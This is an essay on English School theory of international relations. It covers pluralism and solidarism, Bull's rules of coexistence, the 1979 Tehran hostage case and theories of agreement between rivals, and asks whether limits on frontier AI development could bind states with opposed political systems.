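# English School pluralism: rules of coexistence between states with rival political systems, and whether limits on frontier AI can be such rules

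## Pluralism, solidarism and the question about AI

The English School is a loose group of scholars of international relations, at first mostly in Britain, who study how states form something like a society. Linklater and Suganami (2006) describe its approach as highlighting coexistence and cooperation between sovereign states as well as conflict. Pluralists within the school hold that governments with opposed political values can still live under common rules, so long as the rules are few and undemanding: limit violence, keep agreements, and respect each other's jurisdiction. Solidarists think states share enough values, or could come to share enough, to support more numerous and demanding rules and to enforce them together.

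### The British Committee, Wight and Bull

The school grew out of a discussion group, the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, which began meeting in the late 1950s. Its members included academics from several disciplines and people who had worked in diplomacy. According to Buzan (2001), in *The English School*, the American Rockefeller Foundation paid for most of the meetings, and the school got its name from a critic, Roy Jones, whose 1981 article called for its closure.

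In lectures in the 1950s, Martin Wight (1913–72) sorted thinking about international politics into three traditions. Writers in the first, which Wight traced to Machiavelli and Hobbes, see international politics as a contest for power. Writers in the Kantian tradition look beyond states to a community of humankind. Wight placed a "Grotian" tradition between these two, named after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius (1583–1645). Its adherents think that states can live under common rules without a common government.

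Hedley Bull (1932–85) heard those lectures, and *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull* cites his admission that he had felt "in the shadow of Martin Wight's thought" ever since. He was more systematic than Wight, though, and warier of grand traditions. In July 1961 he read the Committee a paper that he published in 1966 as *Society and Anarchy in International Relations*. It appeared in *Diplomatic Investigations*, which Wight edited with the historian Herbert Butterfield and which also contained the essay in which Bull set pluralism against solidarism. His main book, *The Anarchical Society*, followed in 1977. "Anarchical" in that title means only that no government stands above the states.

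### System, society and world society

Bull distinguished an international system from an international society. States form a system when they have enough contact, and enough effect on one another's decisions, that each must take the others into account. A system doesn't require rules. Two empires that watch each other's armies across a frontier and move their own in response form a system even if they have never exchanged an envoy.

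States form an international society when they "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules" (Bull, quoted in Stivachtis, 2018, *Introducing the English School in International Relations Theory*) and also take part in common institutions. English School writers use "institutions" to mean long-standing practices such as diplomacy, international law and even war, rather than organisations like the United Nations, which some of them call "secondary" institutions.

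The balance of power illustrates the distinction. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of realism, which explains world politics mainly by power, argued that states form balances whether or not they wish to. That is a claim about a system. Bull thought the balance of power became an institution only where states knew they were maintaining one and had some common understanding of its purpose. The armies and alliances might look identical from outside whether or not states had that understanding.

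Stivachtis gives the example of European states, which once dealt with one another as members of a society but with the Ottoman Empire as part of a system. Critics objected that even relations within a system involved some rules and working institutions. The objection largely succeeded, and English School writers now tend to treat a system as a very thin society. So the useful question about two hostile states is usually how much society exists between them.

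The third concept is world society, whose members are individual people, the ultimate units of what Bull called "the great society of all mankind." Governments make claims on one another in a society of states, while in a world society a person can make claims on any government, including their own. Buzan sees a possible conflict here, because the more rights individuals hold under international law, the more grounds outsiders have for interfering in a state, and the weaker the sovereignty on which the society of states depends. Andrew Linklater, a later member of the school, welcomes that prospect, which Bull feared. Buzan adds that system, society and world society always exist side by side, in changing proportions, so there is no need to classify the world as only one of them.

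The school's definitions differ on how much the members of an international society must have in common, and the difference matters a good deal for rival governments. In 1977 Bull described the members as conscious of "certain common interests and common values". In the definition he wrote with Adam Watson in 1984, states set up common rules and institutions by dialogue and consent, and recognise a common interest in keeping them. It does not mention common values. Stivachtis's gloss, "like-minded" states, goes further than Bull's words. Wight went further still and assumed that no society of states would come into being without some cultural unity among its members. Buzan grants that much of the historical record, from classical Greece to early modern Europe, supports Wight, but thinks a case can be made that states may build a society without first sharing a culture.

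Governments that despise each other's principles can belong to one international society under the 1984 definition, provided each wants their shared arrangements to last, but they may hardly qualify under the stricter definitions.

### Where the two labels come from

Bull drew the contrast between pluralism and solidarism in "The Grotian Conception of International Society", the second of his 1966 essays. He was arguing with international lawyers, among them Cornelis van Vollenhoven and Hersch Lauterpacht, who had revived Grotius after the two world wars. Benedict Kingsbury, in *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* (1997), sets out what Bull took these "neo-Grotians" to believe. They thought states could act with solidarity in enforcing the law. They saw war as law enforcement, legitimate if it served the interests of international society as a whole. They would also derive law from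 right, or from a general consensus, even where a state had not expressly consented.

Bull contrasted the neo-Grotians with Lassa Oppenheim, an early twentieth-century lawyer who had welcomed the rise of legal positivism, roughly the doctrine that law between states comes from what states have consented to. Bull sided with Oppenheim, judging that the society of states could not yet support what the neo-Grotians wanted from it. He was careful about attributing their views to Grotius himself. Kingsbury thinks he was right to be careful, since Grotius's writing on intervention and third-party enforcement is hard to reduce to definite rules.

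Pluralists hold that states "are capable of agreeing only for certain minimum purposes", in Bull's words, quoted in E-IR's *Pluralist Diplomatic Relations*. Those purposes do not include enforcing the law together. In the pluralist view, sovereignty exists so that political communities can be different and stay different, which leaves little they can agree on. Buzan lists sovereignty, diplomacy and non-intervention, which bars states from interfering forcibly or dictatorially in each other's internal affairs. A government can accept all of these rules while strongly disapproving of its neighbour's constitution. Their value is largely practical, because they guard against the disorder that threatens when there is no world government.

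Solidarists also start from a society of states, but in Buzan's account they allow for shared moral norms, which might limit the use of force and govern how a state treats its own citizens. On this view, sovereignty is compatible with considerable political convergence, as in the European Union, whose members remain states but share many laws. Such an order is almost bound to be more interventionist, because a norm about the treatment of citizens gives outsiders a reason to act when a government breaks it. Buzan distinguishes solidarist society from world society because its members are still states.

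Stivachtis illustrates the two positions with the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011. For a pluralist, Syria remained a sovereign country, responsible for its own territory and people despite the atrocities. A solidarist would put the duty to protect human life first and intervene. A pluralist may also want the killing to stop, but the two differ over whether outsiders have an agreed right to stop it by force, and over how acting without that right would affect everyone else's security.

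Buzan argued in 2001 that pluralism has to rest on some solidarity, and that solidarists need the pluralist framework of separate states to give their order a structure. Some writers have instead treated the two positions as a straight choice, which is how they look in the case of Syria. Buzan's later chapter, *Reconstructing the pluralist–solidarist debate* (2010), places them on a spectrum from thin to thick sets of shared norms, rules and institutions. The spectrum seems the better picture. It fits well with Stivachtis's account of the Cold War, in which a thin global society persisted and two thicker ones formed inside it, around the United States and the Soviet Union. The same government can belong to a thick society with its allies and a thin one with its enemies, and the thickness can vary by subject.

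Both words can also be used either to describe or to recommend. "Pluralism" can mean the claim that states agree on very little, or the view that they should not try to agree on more. "Solidarism" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who thinks that states share few values today but hopes that they will share many more is a pluralist about the facts and a solidarist about the aim.

In 1966 Hedley Bull judged solidarism premature, though Kingsbury notes that he was not necessarily hostile to parts of it as aspirations for the future. *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will* traces his attraction to solidarism in later years, which his realist side kept him from developing into a convincing theory. According to a chapter published by E-IR, Bull also worried that solidarist rules might not reflect a consensus among all members of international society. Members that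 never accepted a rule may see it as the will of the stronger ones.

A pluralist or solidarist claim may describe how states behave or recommend how they should behave, and it helps to ask which. Evidence about what states do can refute a description but not, by itself, a recommendation, although a recommendation that no state will follow is of little use.

### Regime type and frontier AI

Pluralists often have in mind differences of regime type, meaning a state's form of government. The United Kingdom is a liberal democracy, where voters can dismiss the government at a competitive election and courts can rule against it. China is a one-party state, where the Communist Party holds power and no lawful election could hand it to a rival. Each system has its own account of why its rulers are entitled to rule, and a person who accepts one has reason to reject the other. The two states therefore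 lack a shared political morality, meaning agreement on how governments should rule and what they owe to people. They nevertheless exchange ambassadors, sign treaties and sit together on the UN Security Council. The E-IR chapter draws a similar conclusion from the diplomacy of China, India and Brazil, whose aims for international order it finds compatible with a pluralist society even where they differ over some substantive values. This evidence comes from ordinary diplomacy, so it doesn't show how such states would behave if a rule affected something they thought decisive for their power.

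Frontier AI may be such a thing. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some people want governments to limit their development because they fear that humans could lose control of them or that someone could use them to do great harm. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. People who want a firmer limit often propose capping training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

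A limit on frontier AI that only one country observed would restrain only that country's companies. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an effective limit would need both governments to agree, and neither will adopt the other's political principles to get it. States have agreed on embassies and borders across divides as deep as this one. Could a limit on frontier AI also bind governments that reject each other's political principles?

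## What rules of coexistence are and how states keep them

Hedley Bull set out his account of rules between states in the first three chapters of *The Anarchical Society*, starting with societies of any kind. He argued that every society, whatever else its members want, tries to ensure that people are reasonably safe from violence that kills or injures, that they keep their promises, and that their possession of things is stable enough not to face constant challenge. Bull called these three goals elementary because a group that secured none of them would hardly be a society. Most other goals also depend on them. Few farmers, for example, will plant a field if anyone may take the harvest.

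He did not claim that societies pursue these goals fairly or always put them first. A slave-owning society has rules of property, and a society that permits duelling may still punish murder.

Between states, the same goals take a different form. States limit war to be safer from violence, observe treaties as a way of keeping promises, and recognise each other's sovereignty over territory to make possession stable. Bull added some goals particular to states: preserving the society of states itself, staying independent, and having peace as the normal condition. These goals can conflict. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly to keep a balance between the three. Bull thought that great powers, which saw themselves as custodians of the society of states, had generally ranked its preservation above the independence of any one state.

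Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, complains that Bull moves from people to states but says far too little about whether political institutions that differ in form and capacity can share purposes as people do. Older members of the English School mostly avoided this problem by writing about statesmen and diplomats, who plainly can. Bull's argument probably still holds if one reads it the same way, as a claim about what the officials who act for states want and expect from one another.

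### The three complexes of rules

States that all want less violence still need rules to settle which violence is permissible. Bull grouped the rules between states into three sets, which he called complexes.

The most basic rule is the constitutional principle that humanity is organised politically as a society of sovereign states, rather than in some other way, such as a universal empire or a single community of individuals. Governments seldom state this principle, but they act on it whenever they treat another government, and not a church or a company, as the body entitled to sign treaties for a territory.

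Rules of coexistence set the minimum conditions for states to live side by side. They fall into three groups, one for each elementary goal.

Rules about violence reserve war to states, so pirates and private armies have no right to wage it. They also restrict a state's reasons for going to war, its means of fighting, and the spread of the fighting to states that want to stay neutral. These restrictions have changed a great deal. Many nineteenth-century lawyers thought a state could go to war for almost any reason it considered sufficient, whereas the UN Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

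The central rule about agreements is that states must keep them (*pacta sunt servanda*). Treaties on every subject depend on it. Lawyers recognise an exception when circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties signed. A government that wants to escape a treaty can invoke the exception and still profess respect for the rule, which makes the rule easier to evade but probably also helps it to last.

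The rules about jurisdiction require each state to respect every other state's supreme authority over its own territory and people, in return for the same respect. Non-intervention follows from this exchange and applies to governments of every type.

Bull's remaining complex consists of rules of cooperation, which serve aims beyond coexistence, such as lowering tariffs or fighting a disease. States can make such rules only where there is some consensus on the wider aim. A state may leave a tariff agreement and remain a tolerable neighbour, but if it denied that treaties bound it at all, other governments would have reason to doubt every arrangement they had with it.

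The subject of an agreement doesn't always show which complex of rules it belongs to. A fisheries treaty may contain both a rule of coexistence that settles which state controls which waters and a rule of cooperation that commits the parties to rebuilding cod stocks.

### How a habit becomes law

Bull meant more by "rules" than international law. A rule might have the status of law, morality or established practice, or it might be merely operational, one of the "rules of the game" that governments work out without formal agreement and sometimes without discussion.

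Bull described a common sequence by which a rule changes status. States first follow the rule because it works, then make it an established practice, then come to think of it as a moral principle, and finally write it into a legal convention. He thought many of the rules on war, the sea and diplomats developed this way.

One example is diplomatic immunity, which protects diplomats from arrest and from most court proceedings in the host country, and bars that country's officials from entering an embassy without permission. It began as a convenience, because a ruler who wanted a reply to a message had a reason to let the other side's messenger go home alive. From the fifteenth century, Italian states and then others kept permanent embassies in each other's capitals, so the protection had to cover people who stayed for years and ran up debts.

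By the early eighteenth century, governments treated a breach of diplomatic immunity as more than an inconvenience. In 1708 bailiffs acting for London creditors pulled the Russian ambassador, Andrey Matveyev, from his coach and held him for debt. Other ambassadors protested, Queen Anne's government apologised to Peter the Great, and Parliament passed an act making such arrests void. States later codified the rule in a global treaty, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. In its preamble, they expressed the hope that the convention would help friendly relations between nations "irrespective of their differing constitutional and social systems".

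This history fits Bull's sequence only roughly. Many ancient peoples held envoys sacred, so the rule's moral or religious standing may be as old as the habit. But Bull said only that the sequence was not uncommon, and the example still supports the more modest point that states kept the rule for centuries before they signed a general treaty about it.

### Eight functions without a government

Bull argued that for a rule to have any effect, someone has to make, communicate, administer, interpret, enforce, legitimise, adapt and "protect" it. Inside a country, legislatures, officials, courts and police do much of this work. States have no government above them, so they do it themselves. Bull therefore regarded states as the principal institutions of the society they form.

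States make rules by consenting to them, expressly in a treaty or tacitly through custom. They communicate these rules through both words and actions. A government that protests when police search its ambassador's luggage shows other governments that it considers the rule against such searches to be in force. Police who stop at an embassy gate similarly show that their government accepts the rule against entering without permission.

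States administer a rule by doing the routine work it requires. For diplomatic immunity, for example, the host state's foreign ministry keeps a list of accredited diplomats, and the police guard their buildings. International organisations help administer many other rules, but they answer to the states that set them up.

Each government interprets the rules for itself, on the advice of its own lawyers. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented, and an optional protocol to the 1961 convention gives them one way to do so.

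States enforce these rules largely through self-help. A state that thinks another has broken a rule may protest, expel diplomats, stop trade or, in extreme cases, use force. Reciprocity also protects diplomatic immunity. Nearly every state both sends and receives diplomats, so a host that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own at risk.

Legitimising a rule means persuading others that it is valuable in itself, so that they don't recalculate its advantages each time they decide whether to follow it. The Vienna Convention's preamble, for example, cites both ancient practice and the needs of diplomatic work.

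Rules between states are awkward to adapt because there is no legislature to change them. States can negotiate a new treaty, as they did in 1961 when they agreed that diplomats would have no immunity from lawsuits over their private business. Otherwise they withdraw their consent from an old practice and begin to follow another, and for a time it may be unclear whether a state is breaking the old rule or helping to make a new one.

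Bull put the last function, "protecting" the rules, in quotation marks because he meant maintaining the conditions in which rules can work at all, as distinct from enforcing them after a breach. States protect the rules when they stop any one state from becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else, calm an ideological quarrel, or satisfy a discontented power. The rules don't prescribe these measures, and some of the measures are illegal.

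### The five institutions

Bull named five institutions that help states keep these rules. By "institutions", the English School means long-standing practices. The balance of power prevents any state from dictating to the others. International law sets out many of the rules publicly, so governments know what to expect. Diplomacy lets governments exchange information, negotiate and reduce friction, and the ambassadors at a state ceremony are also a visible sign that a society of states exists. Through great-power management, the strongest states control crises among themselves and use their influence over other states.

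The fifth institution is war. Bull saw war as a threat to the society of states, which is why states restrict it. He also thought that states had used war to enforce the law, to stop a power close to dominating the rest and occasionally to bring about just change. The institutions can therefore conflict. States may go to war or break international law to preserve the balance of power, yet the law could not survive for long if one state dominated all the others.

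Hall points out that Bull spends barely three pages on how the eight functions work in international society. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann made a similar complaint in his foreword to the book's second edition. The criticism is fair, because Bull lists what has to be done but says little about when states will do it. Examining a serious breach is a better way to learn that.

### Tehran, 1979

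The Iranian revolution of early 1979 overthrew the Shah, whom the United States had long supported. The International Court of Justice's *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) describes two attacks on the American embassy in 1979, to which the Iranian authorities responded very differently.

On 14 February an armed group seized the embassy and took about 70 people prisoner. Within about 75 minutes, a deputy prime minister arrived with a force of Revolutionary Guards, who ended the attack and returned the compound to the Americans. The Iranian prime minister later sent his regrets and offered to pay for the damage.

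In October the United States admitted the former Shah for medical treatment. It had asked Iran to protect the embassy, and the Iranian foreign minister had twice promised to. But on 4 November several hundred armed militants overran the compound. The guards made no apparent effort to stop them. American diplomats called for help for three hours, but no Iranian force came in time. The militants took the staff hostage and demanded that the United States return the Shah.

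Iran had failed to administer the rule, and within two weeks its leaders also endorsed the breach. On 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, decreed that the hostages would remain captive until the United States handed over the Shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that official approval had turned the militants into agents of the Iranian state, which was now responsible for what they did.

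Iran's leaders claimed an exception to diplomatic immunity rather than rejecting the rule altogether. Khomeini called the US embassy a centre of espionage and declared that people who plotted there "do not enjoy international diplomatic respect". But Iran went on protecting other missions. Khomeini told militants to leave an Iraqi consulate on 6 November, and in January the authorities defended the Soviet embassy against a large crowd. This suggests that the revolutionary government still valued the rule, or at least its relations with the states whose missions it protected.

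The rules on diplomatic immunity already include remedies for spying. A host state can declare a diplomat unwelcome and send that person home, or break off relations, but it may not imprison embassy staff.

The United States began with measures it could take alone. Within ten days of the seizure, it stopped buying Iranian oil and froze Iranian assets in American banks. It later restricted the size of Iran's embassy in Washington, and in April 1980 it broke off relations and banned exports to Iran. Later that month it sent a military force into Iran to rescue the hostages. The force withdrew after equipment failed, and two aircraft collided on the way out. The American government justified the mission as self-defence, and the Court did not rule on whether it was lawful.

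Other states supported the rule more readily than its enforcement. The Security Council called twice in December 1979 for Iran to release the hostages. In January 1980, ten members voted for economic sanctions, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution.

The Court was also nearly united on the rule. In December 1979 it unanimously ordered Iran to free the hostages and restore the embassy, and Iran's foreign minister rejected the order the next day. In the final judgment of May 1980, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the votes, the judges divided 12 to 3 on whether Iran owed compensation but agreed unanimously that it could not keep diplomatic or consular staff in the country for trial or as witnesses. The bench included a Russian, a Pole and a Syrian. The Court also found that Iran's duties came from general international law as well as the Vienna conventions,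 so a state could not escape them simply by leaving the treaties.

None of this freed the hostages quickly. Iran released the last 52 in January 1981, after 444 days, under a settlement mediated by Algeria in which the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian assets. The freeze had given the Americans something to bargain with, but Iranian politics and Iran's new war with Iraq also affected the timing, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to enforcement.

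### Where self-help fails

Iran refused to appear before the Court. Its foreign minister wrote that the hostages were a "marginal and secondary aspect" of a larger problem, 25 years of American interference in Iran. He accused the CIA of complicity in the 1953 coup, and the charge had substance. Each government could describe itself as the injured party, Iran by citing the rule against intervention and the United States by citing the rule protecting its embassy. Courts within a country exist partly to stop people from settling such grievances by force, but the International Court could neither make Iran attend nor enforce its own judgment.

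In *The ILO and Structural Transformation of International Law*, Abi-Saab identifies reciprocity as the driving force of the classical law between states, with reprisals or war in response to "self-interpreted violations" as its negative side. If each state judges its own case, a reprisal that one government considers lawful may look to the other like a new offence and provoke retaliation.

Self-help also favours the strong. The United States could freeze very large Iranian deposits and send aircraft into the Iranian desert, but a small state in the same position could have done neither. Even the United States could not easily respond in kind, because imprisoning Iran's diplomats in Washington would have broken the rule it wanted Iran to keep.

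The rule protecting diplomats survived the Tehran hostage crisis. States went on exchanging embassies, and other governments did not adopt Iran's claim that a host may hold suspected spies as hostages. The rule did not protect the people held in Tehran, and one famous case can't show how often it fails in less visible ones. But the case does show that a rule can remain generally accepted through a long and open violation.

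### Friedmann's two kinds of law

Before Bull, Wolfgang Friedmann, a law professor at Columbia University, had made a similar distinction between coexistence and cooperation in a 1964 book. McDougal and Reisman summarise his thesis in *The Changing Structure of International Law*, a review with the same main title as the book. Friedmann argued that in the classical period governments saw conflict as the main way to pursue the national interest, and international law did little more than regulate that conflict. He called this the law of coexistence. He thought a law of cooperation was developing beside it, as governments found that in many fields they could serve their interests better by working together.

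McDougal and Reisman note that Friedmann admitted the law of coexistence lacks effective sanctions. He still thought it was real law, because the main states recognised and observed it. He thought the law of cooperation was backed by the threat of exclusion. This threat works only if a government values what it would lose, such as the loans it could be denied for breaking a lending institution's rules.

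Friedmann's distinction resembles Bull's, but Friedmann was describing how law had changed over time. Bull was less inclined to see a movement from one kind of rule to the other, and his categories also include moral and operational rules that lawyers would not call law.

McDougal and Reisman objected that Friedmann never settled who decides what the national interest is, and that he used "cooperation" for both an aim and a method of reaching it. They wrote that the common interest behind his law of coexistence "means little more than a stalemate". The criticism has some force, but a stalemate is valuable to both sides when each knows what the other will refrain from doing.

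More recent writers have questioned whether cooperation is the right measure of international law. *Coexistence, Cooperation, Conflict* (Krisch 2017) discusses the lawyer Monica Hakimi's argument that scholars have concentrated too much on cooperation and overlooked how closely law is tied to conflict. The Tehran case fits her view quite well, since both governments used the language of law to pursue their quarrel.

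### Explanation and justification

Bull warned readers not to take his account of the rules as a justification. Showing that war or the balance of power has helped to maintain order does not show that either is good, or that order matters more than justice. He also did not think that the rules arose because the society of states had needs of its own.

Bull did not entirely separate explanation from justification. Later in the same book, he described his argument as "an implicit defence of the states system", as Humphreys (2017) observes in *Bull's Political Vision*. Humphreys also stresses that Bull's judgements were provisional. Bull repeatedly confined them to "the present time", and it is reasonable to revise them now. His explanation doesn't depend on his defence. Someone who wanted to abolish the society of states would still need to know what had kept it in order.

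Bull also conceded that powerful members have the most influence over which violence the rules forbid, which agreements others must honour and which possessions are secure. But he thought that even the weaker members had an interest in some limits on violence, some expectation that states will keep their agreements, and some settled boundaries.

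## How states can accept the same rule for different reasons

Governments that all want limits on violence may want them for unrelated reasons. In *The Anarchical Society*, Hedley Bull described several possible sources of states' sense of a common interest in the elementary goals. States may fear that without these goals violence would be unrestricted, agreements would be unreliable, and any stronger neighbour could end their independence. They may accept restrictions because they expect others to accept the same ones in return. Some may also value the goals for their own sake, and Bull spoke of common values as well as common interests only in this last case.

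Suppose three states sign a treaty against seizing territory by force. The first lost a province in the last war and is afraid of losing another. The second depends on trade and thinks quiet borders are worth more than any land it could take. The third has a constitution that declares wars of conquest wrong. They don't agree on what is wrong with conquest, but the treaty can still work if each has a strong enough reason of its own to keep it.

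Fear and calculation usually work together. A government that fears its neighbours has good reason to want them restrained, but fear alone gives it no reason to restrain itself. It accepts limits on itself when it calculates that its neighbours will not accept limits otherwise.

States can accept the same rule without sharing each other's reasons, but they need to know something about those reasons, because a state that keeps a treaty out of fear may stop once it feels safe.

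Bull said less about why a government should consider itself bound by a rule when following it does the government more harm than good. Kingsbury finds that Bull, in writing about international law, showed little interest in what makes it binding. Grotius had thought that reason could establish what was right even against a moral sceptic, but Bull could not accept this. His account explains why states might want a rule, but leaves unclear what they commit themselves to by accepting one.

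### Practical and purposive association

Terry Nardin, an American political theorist, took up that problem in *Law, Morality, and the Relations of States* (1983). He distinguished two ways people or states can be associated. Members of a purposive association, such as a military alliance or a cartel of oil exporters, cooperate to get something they all want and adopt rules as a means to it. Members of a practical association may have different and even incompatible purposes, but they share a set of rules about how each may pursue its own. Nardin adapted the distinction from the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott and argued that the society of states is fundamentally a practical association.

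The rules for avoiding collisions at sea are practical in this sense because they govern how ships pass each other, whatever the purpose of their voyages. When two powered ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. The captains may be sailing to different ports or serving unfriendly governments, and one may be carrying goods meant to put the other's employer out of business.

Nardin (2011) adds in *Middle-Ground Ethics* that states need common rules most when their religious or material differences are deep. Allies who want the same result can often improvise, but rivals have to know in advance what the other side will refrain from doing, even though their differences make rules harder to agree on.

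In *Ethics of coexistence*, a discussion of Nardin's theory, Chris Brown (1988) warns against treating practical association as the thin end of the spectrum on which Barry Buzan places pluralism and solidarism. A spectrum from minimal to maximal order measures differences of degree, but whether states share a common purpose is a difference of kind. Two states that agree only on clearing pirates out of one strait have a purposive association, though a very thin one. The law on diplomats, treaties and shipping, much of it practical, runs to hundreds of articles.

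The difference matters most when a common purpose lapses. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, dissolved in 1991 because its members no longer shared its purpose, and their duty to defend one another ended with it. They kept protecting each other's embassies because that duty had never depended on the alliance. So the length of an agreement is a poor guide to whether rivals can keep it. They may find it easier to keep a long, detailed agreement that lets each pursue its own aims than a single sentence committing them to a joint goal.

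Nardin argues that rules do not get their authority from serving the purposes of the states that follow them. Brown explains that if they did, each state could decide case by case whether to be bound, and no practice would have authority over anyone. Nardin's model is the common law, the part of English law that grew out of custom and judges' decisions. States may start a practice by signing a treaty, but its authority comes to depend on whether they continue to treat it as binding.

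Realists have attacked this demanding idea in two ways, which Nardin (2007) separates in *Theorizing the International Rule of Law*. Political realists point out that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law, so they doubt that law can restrain a state whose security is at stake, though some allow that it might where the stakes are low. Legal realists think that all law, domestic and international, is an instrument of policy. Nardin names Myres McDougal, one of Friedmann's reviewers, as an influential legal realist. Nardin replies that anyone who holds this view cannot distinguish law that limits power from law that the powerful merely use.

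That reply is effective against the legal realists, because people plainly do draw the distinction. It is less effective against the political realists. Nardin says he is examining a possible relationship among states that is "far from being fully realized". Explaining why actual governments would enter it still requires something like the fear and calculation Bull describes.

The two accounts differ most over emergencies. Older members of the English School tended to let moral limits give way when a state's "vital" or "supreme" interests were at stake. Nardin calls this compromise incoherent unless someone can explain how an interest cancels an obligation. He may be right, but a government that fears for its survival is likely to set the limits aside anyway. Anyone drafting a rule for rivals has to expect each to claim an emergency at some point, so it is safer to settle beforehand what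 counts as one.

### States that do not see themselves as members

Brown raised a further difficulty for Nardin. A state may not wish to see itself as a member of international society. It may, for example, regard itself as a religious community carrying out God's will in the world, in which case an argument from the duties of membership gives it no reason to accept a rule.

Brown's own partial answer is that even states that blatantly violate diplomatic immunity generally claim that their case is exceptional and do not reject the practice. Iran's leaders made this argument about the American embassy in 1979.

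A government can easily plead an exception, and may do so insincerely. But it would hardly bother unless it expected its audience to accept the rule, and its critics can quote the plea back at it later. The answer is weaker against a government that rejects the whole practice, as revolutionary Russia came close to doing. Leon Trotsky, its first commissar for foreign affairs, reportedly expected to issue a few proclamations and then close his department. Within weeks his government was negotiating an armistice with Germany, and by the end of 1924 Britain, Italy and France had all recognised it. It sent envoys to capitalist countries while sponsoring the Communist International, which worked to overthrow their governments.

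Nardin could therefore say that a state becomes a member by what it does, whatever it calls itself. He makes a parallel point in *Middle-Ground Ethics*, that states are sovereign because people believe they are and treat them that way. Judging membership by conduct seems the right answer to Brown, but outsiders then cannot distinguish a state that behaves like a member only while it is weak from one that intends to keep doing so.

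Another of Brown's criticisms concerns poor states. A practical association has no common purpose of reducing poverty, yet desperate poverty can keep a state from taking any effective part in the association, leaving it with undeniable rights that it cannot exercise. Brown thought this gave richer members a reason to help that was rooted in what membership requires and did not depend on self-interest. His argument also bears on reciprocity, because a rule that gives every state the same formal right may be worth a great deal to some and almost nothing to others.

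### What happens when power shifts

Philosophers and lawyers have described several ways people who disagree about morality can still reach an agreement. Three are useful for thinking about rival states.

| Form of agreement | What the parties share | What they do not share | If power shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus vivendi | Terms that suit each of them at present | Aims, or a moral reason for the terms | The side that gains may drop the terms |
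| Overlapping consensus | Principles that each thinks right | The wider doctrine from which each derives them | Each side goes on supporting the principles |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | A form of words or a particular practice | A theory that would justify it | The result depends on each side's own reasons |

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls 1987) illustrates a modus vivendi with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and they make sure that both states know this. Each state also has an interest in its reputation for honouring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change.

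He was writing about the citizens of a democracy. He imagined three groups who support the same principles of political justice. The first has a religious faith that teaches toleration. The second holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third doesn't base its support on a wider doctrine, but finds that the political values concerned normally outweigh whatever opposes them. The three groups agree on a moral conception, and each accepts it for its own moral reasons.

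Rawls's test is whether a group would still support the principles if it became dominant. The three groups would, but Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would not have, because both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Any toleration between them would last only until one side was strong enough to end it.

Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each Catholic or Lutheran prince in the Holy Roman Empire could decide the religion of his own territory. In 1629, after a string of victories, the Catholic emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to hand back church lands taken since 1552, and he presented the order as enforcement of the 1555 settlement. He used his strength to impose his own reading of the agreement instead of rejecting it, which may be the more common way for a modus vivendi to fail.

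Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, disputes Rawls's pessimism about agreements that rest on self-interest. She argues that such an agreement can remain stable as power changes hands, provided it is self-enforcing. She draws on formal models of democracy by Adam Przeworski, Barry Weingast, James Fearon and others, which set out when self-interest is enough to make people comply. In Przeworski's model, a party that loses an election accepts defeat because it expects a fair chance of winning later. Basu concludes that people who care only about their own advantage can still restrain themselves, and will even take on burdensome habits of cooperation to sustain the agreement.

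The Empire's later history partly supports her. Under the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly met separately on religious questions and had to settle them by agreement, so neither could outvote the other. This arrangement lasted until the Empire ended in 1806. Neither faith approved of the other's doctrine in 1648, but both had accepted terms that would still hold if their relative numbers changed.

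Basu's argument is about citizens, though, and applies only partly to states. Losing parties wait because they expect another turn, and a government that breaks the rules faces many citizens who may resist together. A state that fears its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has no later turn to wait for. If only two or three states matter, there may also be no other state strong enough to punish a defector. Self-interest can therefore support a rule through ordinary shifts in power, but probably not through a shift that one side expects to be decisive.

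A modus vivendi may also become firmer. Basu notes that Rawls thought an overlapping consensus could develop from one, as people who first accepted a constitution for advantage came to value it. Bull describes much the same change among states, from habit to moral principle. Neither Rawls nor Bull thought the change was inevitable, and rivals who have just signed an agreement can't count on it.

Some writers use "modus vivendi" more broadly, for agreements that people support out of custom or personal values as well as interest. Rawls and Basu use it only for agreements that people support purely out of interest.

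In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two ways people can agree without settling all the reasoning behind their agreement. They may agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires, or agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right. Agreement on abstract formulas helps people write a constitution, and agreement on particular practices helps them live under it.

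The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known international example. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

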